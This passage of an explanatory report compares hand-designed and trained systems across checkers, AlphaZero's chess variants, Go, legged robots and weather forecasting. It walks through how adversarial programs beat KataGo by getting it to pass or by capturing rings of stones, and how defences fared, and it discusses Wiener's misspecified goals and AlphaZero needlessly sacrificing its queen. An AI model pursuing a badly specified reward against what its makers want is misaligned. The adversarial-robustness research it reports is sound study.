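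Samuel replied in the same journal that September that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from those by rules the programmer specified.

The two men were partly talking about different things. A machine can exceed its maker by playing better, by doing something the maker could not predict, or by pursuing something the maker did not want.

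Samuel's experiment showed that a machine could play better than the person who programmed it. Learning is not necessary for this, since Deep Blue learned very little and still beat a world champion whom none of its builders could have beaten.

Unpredictable play does not require learning either. Programmers can usually find out a search program's next move only by running the search. Learning adds to the difficulty, because they may know every line of the program and still not know why it ended up with a particular weight. Wiener's practical worry was that machines would act so fast that people might understand what a machine had done only when it was too late to stop it.

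Wiener's example of an unwanted goal was a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice national survival. Samuel's point about will does not resolve this problem, because the machine needs no will of its own to cause it. The machine pursues the wrong goal because its programmers specified the wrong goal, and give-away checkers is a small version of the same error.

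Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. He was right that people supply the goal, but that supports Wiener's warning about how much harm a badly stated goal could do. Learned weights count as "put in" only if the phrase covers everything that follows from the learning rules and the games played. In that broad sense Samuel's claim is true, but it no longer limits what a machine can do.

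Samuel wrote that programs like his checkers player needed reprogramming for each new application. He thought a randomly connected network that learned from reward and punishment should be more general, but he considered practical versions a long way off.

### AlphaZero's loop

Turing asked in 1953 whether a machine could learn to play chess and improve game by game from its own experience. According to Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, this happened in full only recently, with AlphaZero. The program, from the AI company DeepMind, reached state-of-the-art strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It has no list of terms like Samuel's. A neural network with adjustable weights θ takes a position s and produces two outputs:

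(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, that gives an initial estimate of which moves deserve attention. The number v estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win).

The program improves by repeating three steps:

- *Search.* From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It starts with the moves that p favours. At the end of each line, the network evaluates the position, and the program carries that value back to update its estimate of every earlier move. It then usually plays the move it has explored most.
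- *Self-play.* The program plays both sides until the rules of the game give a result. Some random variation early in each game keeps it from repeating itself.
- *Training.* An algorithm adjusts θ so that p moves closer to what the search preferred and v moves closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60 per cent and another 10 per cent, but the search finds that the more probable move loses a knight four moves later. The search then runs most of its simulations on the other move. Training raises the probability the network gives that move in this position and, to some extent, in similar ones. The next search starts from better probabilities and can find subtler mistakes.

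AlphaZero is a hybrid in this report's terms. People programmed the rules of the game, the search and the scale of rewards, and all of its judgement about positions came from training.

### Nine new versions of chess

Tomašev and colleagues, who included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, used AlphaZero to test nine changes to the rules of chess. They changed one rule at a time and kept the same board and pieces. For each version they trained a network from scratch, with the same settings and a million training steps.

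Five of the versions allowed moves that ordinary chess forbids. The researchers counted how often AlphaZero used these moves in 10,000 games played at one second per move.

| Version | New option | Games that used it | Share of all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 94% | 2.4% |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also advance two squares from the third rank | 88% | 1.2% |
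| Pawn-back | Pawns may step backwards | 96.3% | not given |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 99.6% | 11.4% |
| Self-capture | Players may take their own pieces | 52.5% | 0.7% |

The same learning method evidently made use of the new rules without anyone explaining what sideways pawn moves are good for. How well it played is less certain, because no strong players of these versions existed for comparison. The researchers relied instead on Kramnik's judgement and on the small size of the rule changes.

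The *method* transferred to new rules, but there is little reason to expect that a *trained network* would. Ordinary chess has no sideways pawn moves, so a network trained on it would have no basis for giving them a high probability. Its estimates of results would also be unreliable. For example, the Chigorin Defence, an opening for Black, is slightly inferior but playable in ordinary chess. With sideways pawn moves, AlphaZero won every game as White from that opening in a small sample at longer thinking times. The old network's estimates would not reflect this change. The search would help somewhat, because it follows the programmed rules, but it would still start with the wrong moves and rely on the wrong evaluations. Tomašev and colleagues retrained AlphaZero for every version, so their results do not measure how large this handicap would be.

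A chess program with a hand-written evaluation has a similar problem. If someone changes the code that lists legal moves, the search can use the new moves at once, but the evaluation still reflects the old game. A bonus for a castled king is useless when castling is illegal, and an advanced pawn should be worth more in Torpedo, where a two-square advance produced a new queen in 28.7 per cent of games. People have to work out the new weights, and before AlphaZero, gaining the necessary experience required many people to play the new game for years. Tomašev and colleagues say that AlphaZero can simulate the equivalent of decades of human play in a day. Samuel's program could have relearned its weights for a changed game, but if the change made some new property important, he would have had to write a term for it.

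AlphaZero's retraining is still maintainer repair, because people entered the new rule and restarted the training. Such repair works when the rules are exact and someone knows them. Samuel listed this condition in 1959 as a requirement for this kind of study, and added that many economically important problems do not meet it. A later American defence research programme tested rule changes in the middle of play, which leave no time for maintainer repair.

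AlphaZero also produced a harmless example of Wiener's unwanted goals. In the self-capture games it occasionally took its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. Its training rewarded a win and gave no extra credit for a quick one, so losing a queen did not reduce its reward if it still won. Samuel had met the same problem with two kings against one, where every move seemed to lead to a win and nothing in the scoring favored a faster one. He fixed it by lowering the score slightly for each extra move.

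### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When a group loses its last liberty, the opponent captures all of it.

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, learned Go by AlphaZero's method with some hand-written additions to the network's input. It plays far better than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. This attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker could not see or change the network's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

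A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a handwritten rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the attack:

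1. The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo ignores several chances to save the ring, and the attacker captures it, which usually decides the game.

Without search, the repaired KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to this attacker. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The original KataGo, without the passing rule, still lost 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of a typical game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

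The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Training it took a substantial amount of computing, about 14 per cent of what went into KataGo, but the method it learned was simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of its games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that he beat the strongest KataGo-based bot then available on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games. He captured the ring in the fifteenth too, but the bot had enough points left to win. In another game he beat a KataGo bot after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

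Other programs have the same weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, which a different team had trained, and other people have used ring attacks against several more. Professionals and enthusiasts had widely used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

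### Why rings cause trouble

Wu proposed an explanation in an online discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, the layers have to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group is shaped like a line or a branching tree, because each total travels outwards and stops. In a ring, a total can come back to where it started. If the ring has three liberties, a count with no record of where it began might reach three after one lap and six after two. The network would then treat a group in danger as safe.

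A programmer can avoid counting the same points twice by keeping a list of those already counted. A network could learn an equivalent method, but it would take up more of the network's capacity, and training did little to favor it. Wu guessed that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. They are so rare in professional play that Go news outlets report them.

Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the general idea. As evidence, he noted that editing the position to break the ring removes KataGo's error, even when the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network when they compared two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. The network's activity was much the same up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26.

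In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program was roughly as strong as top human players. It won two of three games against professionals, one of them only after its opponent agreed to avoid a corner pattern that the program had mishandled. A retrained attacker beat it with rings in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

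Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The result suggests that neighbour-to-neighbour counting, one part of his explanation, is not the whole cause. It is consistent with the other part, because the transformer also learned from self-play and probably saw very few dangerous rings. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge. The rules of Go cover rings, so rings were a novel condition for KataGo only because its training data contained so few.

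### What the defences achieved

In December 2022 KataGo's training run began to include positions with rings already on the board. At first 0.08 per cent of practice games started from them, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

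Tseng and colleagues continued the attacks on later KataGo networks and tried two defences of their own. In one, they used a transformer. In the other, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against each new attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo.

| Network attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
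| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers with different amounts of training, so the rise from 47 to 65 per cent does not show that KataGo became weaker during 2023. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

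Every defence worked well against the attack it had trained on, but much less well when later attackers changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. These differences seem minor to people, and an experienced player can easily explain to a novice how to defend against all of them. Thousands of examples apparently taught the network particular kinds of ring instead of the general idea. XCON's engineers had a similar problem, because each correction covered one more special case, but they could at least read the rule they had changed.

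Another attacker exploited a weakness that did not involve rings. It beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but could not because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though the network's input explicitly marks such illegal moves.

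The hand-written rule about passing stopped that attack completely, but this does not show that designed programs are safer. The passing error was easy to state exactly, whereas Wu and his colleagues had no simple rule that would make the network judge every ring correctly. There was also no comparably strong hand-written Go program to test with the same kind of attack. An attacker has unlimited time to find a mistake in any program with fixed behaviour and can then exploit it repeatedly. Deep Blue never faced an opponent trained on millions of its own positions.

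The copies of KataGo in these experiments had stopped learning before the games began, so they could not learn to avoid old tricks, as Wiener expected a learning machine to do. Tseng and colleagues suggest several remedies, including updating the program while an attacker is still searching for a way to beat it. They calculate that in their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks would let a defender train against many more.

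## Walking robots: model-based control and trained control

AlphaZero could look ahead reliably because the rules of chess are exact. Software that moves a legged robot also has to predict what happens next, but nobody can write exact rules for mud, loose gravel or a greasy floor. Some engineers write an approximate model of the robot and the ground, which a computer uses to plan many times a second. Others train a neural network in a simulator and then copy it onto the robot. Much of the evidence comes from ANYmal, a four-legged robot that researchers at ETH Zurich have tested with both methods.

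### Planning one second ahead

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the beginning of the plan, measures what happened and plans again. Grandia, Jenelten and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptive Locomotion through Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe a version for ANYmal that works on this problem at every update:

minimise Φ(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ L(x(t), u(t), t) dt

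subject to x(0) = x̂, dx/dt = f(x, u, t) and g(x, u, t) = 0

- x(t) is the state of the robot, mainly the position, tilt and speed of its torso and the angles of its 12 joints. x̂ is the state that the sensors measure now.
- u(t) is what the controller can choose, in essence the forces at the feet and the speeds of the joints.
- L is the cost at each moment. It grows as the torso and feet depart from the desired motion. It also includes penalties for placing a foot off a safe surface, relying on more friction than the ground offers, or hitting the terrain with a knee. Φ estimates the cost after the plan ends.
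- f is the written model of how forces move the body.
- g contains conditions that the plan should meet exactly. A foot in the air exerts no force, and a foot on the ground does not move.

The plan covers 1 second, and the computer revises it 100 times a second, with about 5,000 unknowns each time. To keep up, it makes one improvement to the previous plan each time instead of searching for the best plan. In simulated tests, this raised the quantity the planner tries to minimise by less than 10 per cent.

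The model assumes that a planted foot does not move, so it leaves out slipping and sinking. Its friction coefficient is a fixed number, as in the braking formula. It also ignores the forces that the legs exert on the torso as they speed up or slow down. The order and timing of the steps are set outside the optimisation, and short hand-written reactions deal with a foot that lands early or late.

A model that leaves out more can make a robot fall. Grandia and colleagues tried a common simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid block with its legs in a fixed pose. When the torso pitches by 30 degrees, this model misplaces the centre of mass by 2.6 cm, equivalent to ignoring a 3.6 kg weight at the tip of the robot. ANYmal almost tipped over when it used this model to climb a 35 cm box.

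Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *RL + Model-based Control*, used an even simpler model, a weight on top of a pendulum whose length can change. Its forward acceleration is

a = (r − p)(g + ḧ) / z

where r is the position of the centre of mass along the ground, p is the average point at which the feet press down, z is the height of the centre of mass, ḧ is its upward acceleration and g is gravity. If the centre of mass stays 32 cm up and is 5 cm ahead of p, the robot accelerates forward at 1.5 m/s². The formula has no term for tilting. An MPC controller based on it could trot, but it fell when bounding or galloping at high speed, because the body has to pitch in those gaits.

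### Training over random conditions

In reinforcement learning, the controller is a *policy*, π, a network that turns sensor readings into target angles for the joints. A simulator gives it a reward r at each time step for following the commanded speed and direction, and deducts points for faults such as slipping or hitting a knee. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

π* = argmax_π E_ξ [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

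The factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol ξ stands for the conditions of a simulated run, such as friction, the robot's mass, the pushes it receives and the shape of the terrain. The simulator draws new values for each run, so E_ξ is an average over these conditions. A policy that walks perfectly on dry concrete but falls on wet tiles gets a lower average than one that can walk on both.

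Before putting their policy on a real robot, Kang and colleagues trained it in simulation with randomly drawn friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.25, bumps of up to 10 cm, slopes of up to 10 degrees, and sudden pushes that changed the robot's speed by up to 1.5 m/s in each direction. A wet ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a slope of 8 degrees would fall within these ranges, even if no engineer had thought of it. This method, called *domain randomisation*, widens the training distribution until it includes many of the new conditions a robot meets in the real world. Ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 would still lie outside it. Good average performance in training can also hide a rare weakness, as it did with KataGo and rings of stones.

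A real robot has no sensor for friction, so two ETH Zurich projects trained ANYmal in two stages. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, first trained a "teacher" that received the exact terrain, friction and pushes from the simulator. A "student" then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only current and recent readings from the robot's own sensors. It had to infer a slippery floor from how the legs responded. The simulator also adjusted the terrain to favour ground that the policy could cross 50 to 90 per cent of the time.

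Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a map of the ground ahead and deliberately corrupted it during training. The map had ordinary errors in 60 per cent of runs. In 30 per cent its heights were far off, as they would be in deep snow, and in 10 per cent it was useless. The student therefore learned when to rely on the map and when to feel the ground with its legs.

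People wrote the simulator, the rewards and the ranges of random variation used to train these controllers. They also wrote the basic stepping motion that ANYmal's network adjusts. ANYmal's controller is therefore a hybrid, although most of its skill came from training.

### Random steps and stepping stones

Kang and colleagues compared two controllers based on the pendulum model. The first used MPC to plan with the model directly. The second was a policy that learned to imitate motions planned with the same model, and it trained in a simulation of the robot's whole body. The policy learned to pitch slightly when bounding, although the motions it imitated had no pitch.

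Kang and colleagues tested the learned policy and the MPC controller on a simulated field of square blocks of random height. The robot had to travel 5 m within 10 seconds without its body touching the ground, and each controller got 20 trials for each combination of block size and height. The learned policy did significantly better, but the size of the gap is hard to state because the paper shows the success rates only as colours on a chart. In another test, they pushed the robot for one second while it trotted in place, and the two controllers withstood similar forces.

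The written model also helped the trained policy. Kang and colleagues trained another policy on motions from a simple rule that ignored the physics of a jump. With that policy, the robot slid along the ground when it was supposed to hop with all four feet at once.

Grandia and colleagues sent a simulated ANYmal robot over a course of slopes, gaps and stepping stones, using either their own model predictive controller or the learned controller of Miki and colleagues. With the model predictive controller, the robot completed the course. With the learned controller, it crossed the rough ground at both ends but fell between the stepping stones when it started from the left and off a narrow passage when it started from the right. Grandia and colleagues do not report the number of trials.

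| | Random steps | Stepping stones |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both controllers | Simulated robot, terrain, underlying pendulum model | Simulated robot, course, nominal gait |
| Preparation of the learned controller | Training on blocks up to 15 cm high | No specific training on stepping stones |
| Preparation of the model-based controller | A flat-ground model, adjusted for terrain height | Software that finds safe footholds and plans each step onto them |
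| Better result | Learned | Model-based |

Each time, the makers of the winning controller had prepared it for the terrain. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of preparation than for which method copes better with surprises. Miki and colleagues had anticipated the fall. They wrote that the robot cannot see the ground hidden behind an edge, so the policy treats the surface as continuous and the robot may step off.

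Grandia and colleagues concluded more broadly that learned controllers of the time were mostly reactive and planned ahead poorly. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that a standard reinforcement-learning policy never succeeded on stepping stones, gaps or balance beams, while a policy with a world model, a learned component that makes predictions, succeeded on 96.9 per cent of the stepping-stone runs. Learned controllers can evidently handle such terrain, but standard training may not be enough.

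MPC also has weaknesses on stepping stones. When the real ANYmal walked over wooden blocks 20 cm square, the perception software sometimes lost track of a block from one moment to the next. The planned step could then fail, and the robot had to rely on a hand-written reaction to recover. Grandia and colleagues also found that a strong push towards a foot that is about to lift can make the controller fail, because it cannot change the order of its steps. They suggested adding reinforcement learning for such cases.

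### ANYmal outdoors

The 2020 ANYmal controller gives better evidence about genuinely new conditions, because it walked on materials that its simulator did not contain. Lee and colleagues trained it only on rigid ground, such as hills and steps, and it had no cameras. They then compared it with an earlier model-based controller on real robots. The trained controller averaged 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, while the older one averaged 0.20 m/s on both. In thick vegetation, the trained controller averaged 0.25 m/s and the older one failed. These averages overstate the older controller's performance because they leave out its falls, after which an operator had to reset the robot.

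In indoor tests, the researchers attached a 10 kg load to the robot, equal to 22.7 per cent of its weight. They had never simulated this load. The robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm with the learned controller, but could not climb any with the model-based one.

Mud and plants were new materials, but their effects on the legs were probably similar to conditions in training. A foot that sinks into mud behaves much like one that lands on ground that is lower than expected, and a branch that catches a leg acts like a push. The simulator had included uneven ground and outside forces, so the policy had learned responses that also worked in a forest.

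Training also produced a reflex that nobody had specified. When a front foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 cm, compared with about 13 cm on flat ground. Engineers had written such reflexes into earlier controllers as rules, often triggered by foot contact. The learned controller also responded when an obstacle hit the middle of the shin, which a rule triggered by foot contact would miss. The reflex was a new way of doing the intended job, so it does not count as success at an unanticipated task.

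Team CERBERUS replaced its model-based controller with Lee and colleagues' controller for an underground contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The new controller drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. In the finals, which CERBERUS won, four robots with the 2022 controller covered more than 1,700 m without a fall. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that the course mixed tunnels, caves and urban structures, and that the supervisor never had to tell the robot which gait to use.

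Miki and colleagues also took ANYmal on a 2.2 km mountain hike in Switzerland. It finished in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It never fell, and it stopped only for fresh batteries and a loose shoe. The hike shows resilience, but it can't be used to compare trained control with model-based control because no model-based controller walked the same trail.

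Smaller tests examined what happened when the map was wrong. When ANYmal stepped onto a foam block that looked solid, the policy lowered its estimate of the ground's height as soon as the foot sank, and kept the new estimate after the foot had left the foam. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, raised its estimate and climbed. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout, but its memory of recent readings let it adapt within seconds.

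### Spot's hybrid controller

Boston Dynamics sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories and mines, so its controller has to work at sites its engineers have never seen. The company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how Spot first relied on MPC alone. Spot evaluated dozens of plans with different step patterns in less than a millisecond, and a scoring function picked one. Falls were hundreds of hours apart on average. But running so many planners used a lot of computing power, and changing the scoring function to fix one kind of fall could make Spot perform worse in other situations, a problem XCON's engineers also had with their rules.

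Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* dates the change to software release 4.0. The company kept MPC for what it already did well and trained a policy for the part of the strategy that was hard to program, so Spot no longer had to run many planners at once. Training used more than a million simulations with random stairs, roughness and friction. A test fleet then walked for over 2,000 hours a week. When engineers could reproduce a fall in the simulator, they added it to the training or test scenarios, a form of maintainer repair that uses new training examples instead of new rules.

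Boston Dynamics says that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery or irregular surfaces, but publishes no before-and-after rates. It also acknowledges that the hybrid largely inherits the limits of the written model. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), a policy that controlled Spot without MPC ran at more than 5.2 m/s, over three times the default controller's top speed, which suggests how tight those limits are. However, this speed is little evidence of how the robot would cope with an unfamiliar site.

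### Learned corrections to a written model

Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a policy to correct an MPC controller for a simulated two-legged robot. The policy adjusts the model's predicted accelerations, the path of the swinging foot and the length of each step in time. MPC then calculates the forces, so the plan still respects written limits on friction and force. They ran 100 trials on each terrain, with these results at the hardest settings:

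| Terrain | MPC alone | MPC with learned corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Regular stairs, 10 cm high | 1% | 86% |
| Stairs going up and down at random | 15% | 85% |
| Blocks up to 7 cm above or below the floor | 68% | 89% |
| Slippery floor, friction as low as 0.05 | 5% | 74% |

On the regular stairs, a policy without MPC succeeded in 15 per cent of trials, but it used the simulator's default rewards for two-legged walking and might have done better with more tuning. The correction to the foot's path mattered most, and versions without it succeeded on the stairs only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The robot had no cameras, so it raised its foot only after touching a stair, up to 10 cm higher than the written path. On the slippery floor it took shorter, quicker steps. The policy had trained on the same kinds of terrain, so the gain shows that learning can repair known gaps in a model, but not how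 the combination would handle an unknown gap.

The written part can also choose the footsteps. Lee, Hong and Kim (2024), in *Integrating Model-Based Footstep Planning with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Legged Locomotion*, used a pendulum model to calculate the *capture point*, the place where a robot would have to put its foot to come to a stop:

ξ = r + v / √(g/z)

Here r is the position of the centre of mass, v its speed and z its height. For a centre of mass 0.62 m high moving at 1 m/s, the capture point is 25 cm ahead. The planner places each step relative to this point to keep the robot moving, and a learned policy determines how to reach that step. The policy was trained only on flat ground but could also walk on uneven terrain. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (Ly, Le and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines a written foothold planner with five learned walking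 policies. The humanoid finished a simulated 85 m course in 18 of 20 attempts.

### Untrained terrain and damaged legs

Recent tests have moved on to humanoids, which are harder to balance. Their controllers were trained to walk, unlike the general-purpose language models that have since steered a simulated humanoid. *HC2Robot* (2026) reports tests of a Unitree G1 robot on courses that combined stairs, gaps and slopes. These were familiar from training, but their order and the transitions between them were new. The robot completed 20 of 20 runs at the easiest level, 19 at the next and 17 at the hardest.

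In *Watch Your Step* (2026), a G1 crossed a 0.55 m gap and jumped down a 0.6 m drop, both outside the training distribution. It slowed down before both and also lowered its body before the drop, although it had not been rewarded for either behavior. The researchers suspect that it slowed down because of uncertainty in its terrain map. In 2022, Miki and colleagues had suggested that an explicit measure of uncertainty might make a robot more careful at edges.

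Results on longer courses are mixed. *SSR* (2026) describes a humanoid that had high success rates on a 90 cm gap and a 45 cm platform it had not encountered in training, then walked 1.3 km through an industrial park without a misstep. In *RPL* (2026), a G1 completed only 6 of 10 runs over slopes, stairs and stepping stones, where a single misstep ended the run. It also climbed a curved staircase whose shape and lighting were new to it.

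Damage to the body is a more severe test, because the robot's own mechanics change. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents a single policy that controls different robots, using a long record of recent movement to infer what kind of body each one has. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it switched to walking on the other three legs within seconds. It also adjusted to stilts that made its legs longer relative to its body than any in training. After the researchers cut off its lower legs, a change not covered in training, the robot took tens of seconds to start walking on its knees. An MPC controller with the original leg lengths in its model would need new measurements from an engineer, or a separate routine to estimate them.

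## Weather forecasting: physics models and learned models on record-breaking events

Weather forecasting allows a fairer comparison than ANYmal's mountain hike. Researchers can run physics models and learned models for the same past dates and compare every forecast with the weather that followed, including on days when a place set a record for heat, cold or wind. Groups that did this in 2025 and 2026 reached opposite conclusions, partly because they disagreed about how to score forecasts.

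### Equations and reanalysis

A *physics model* divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture of each cell. Written equations give the rate at which each value is changing. The computer calculates the change over a short time step, updates every cell and repeats until it reaches the forecast date. The leading physics model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution version, HRES, uses cells about 9 km wide in 137 layers, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026).

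The equations hold for winds of any strength. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the winds of a tropical cyclone nearly obey a simple balance, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025):

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, g is gravity and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees north and 50 km from the centre, the surface of equal pressure has to slope by 2.0 m per kilometre for a wind of 30 m/s and by 7.6 m per kilometre for 60 m/s. The same equation applies to both winds, whether or not anyone has measured a 60 m/s wind there.

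Physics models also rely on assumptions that can fail. They use simplified formulas to represent processes smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds. A formula that works for ordinary storms could be wrong for an extreme one, like the fixed friction coefficient in the braking example.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, M:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

FourCastNet, the model that Sun and colleagues studied, takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. A five-day forecast therefore needs 20 steps, each starting from the output of the one before. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the weather that actually occurred. Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics models.

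The training data usually come from ERA5, a *reanalysis* that reconstructs past weather everywhere on Earth. ECMWF produced it by combining decades of observations with an earlier version of its physics model. Most learned models also get their starting conditions from a physics-based system. They therefore depend a good deal on physical equations, even though they don't use them to calculate each step of a forecast.

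A learned model's training data for a place extends only as far as the local record. If the hottest August reading in a grid cell was 40 °C, training never penalised the network for getting 42 °C wrong there, and its output above 40 °C depends on how it extrapolates. A physics model has no such limit. The limit is less strict for a network that covers the whole planet, because what it learned in Baghdad, where 42 °C is ordinary, might help it in London, where 42 °C would be new.

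### Training without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues tested both possibilities by restricting FourCastNet's training data. From ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data. Because stronger storms have lower pressure, it removed roughly the cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three of five categories. They then tested the model on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, which in ERA5 meant a pressure below 970 hPa.

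They compared five versions of the training data and trained five copies of the network on each, starting from different random weights.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the western Pacific | Storms there strengthened, many to below 970 hPa |
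| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic | Storms there strengthened, many to below 970 hPa |

The random removal shows that the network failed because the strong storms in particular were missing, not merely because it had less data.

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h within 24 hours in 2023. With strong cyclones in the training data, nearly all the network's forecasts took Lee to Category 5, about a day late. Without strong cyclones in the training data, every forecast weakened the storm at first, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from storms that had already passed the 988 hPa limit, the network weakened them, back towards the pressures it had trained on. The output gave no sign of the error, so a forecaster would have had no reason to switch to another model.

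The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the full version on ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The network's training data still included very low pressures, because Sun and colleagues had kept winter storms from outside the tropics, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa. Training on these storms did not help, probably because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air masses drive winter storms, and their pressure and wind are only loosely related. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing moisture, and its wind rises steeply as its pressure falls.

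Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped the network forecast those in the western Pacific. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly indicate the region. The network trained without western Pacific examples matched the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there and did worse on the rest, perhaps because it was trained on fewer strong storms overall.

They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed the wind balance given above. Within about 200 km of a storm's centre, even the full version's forecasts violated the balance, although they got the storms' strength roughly right. The lack of training examples therefore explains the failure better than the lack of physics, and forcing a network to respect the balance might not fix it. The cost of training limited the experiment to one model and one kind of weather. The experiment also can't be repeated with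 a physics model, because a physics model has no training archive from which to remove storms.

### The Dubai storm of 2024

A storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 provided a less artificial test. It killed five people and caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, averaged the rain over a 100 by 100 km square around the city and found a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data, which covered 1979 to 2020, was 33 mm.

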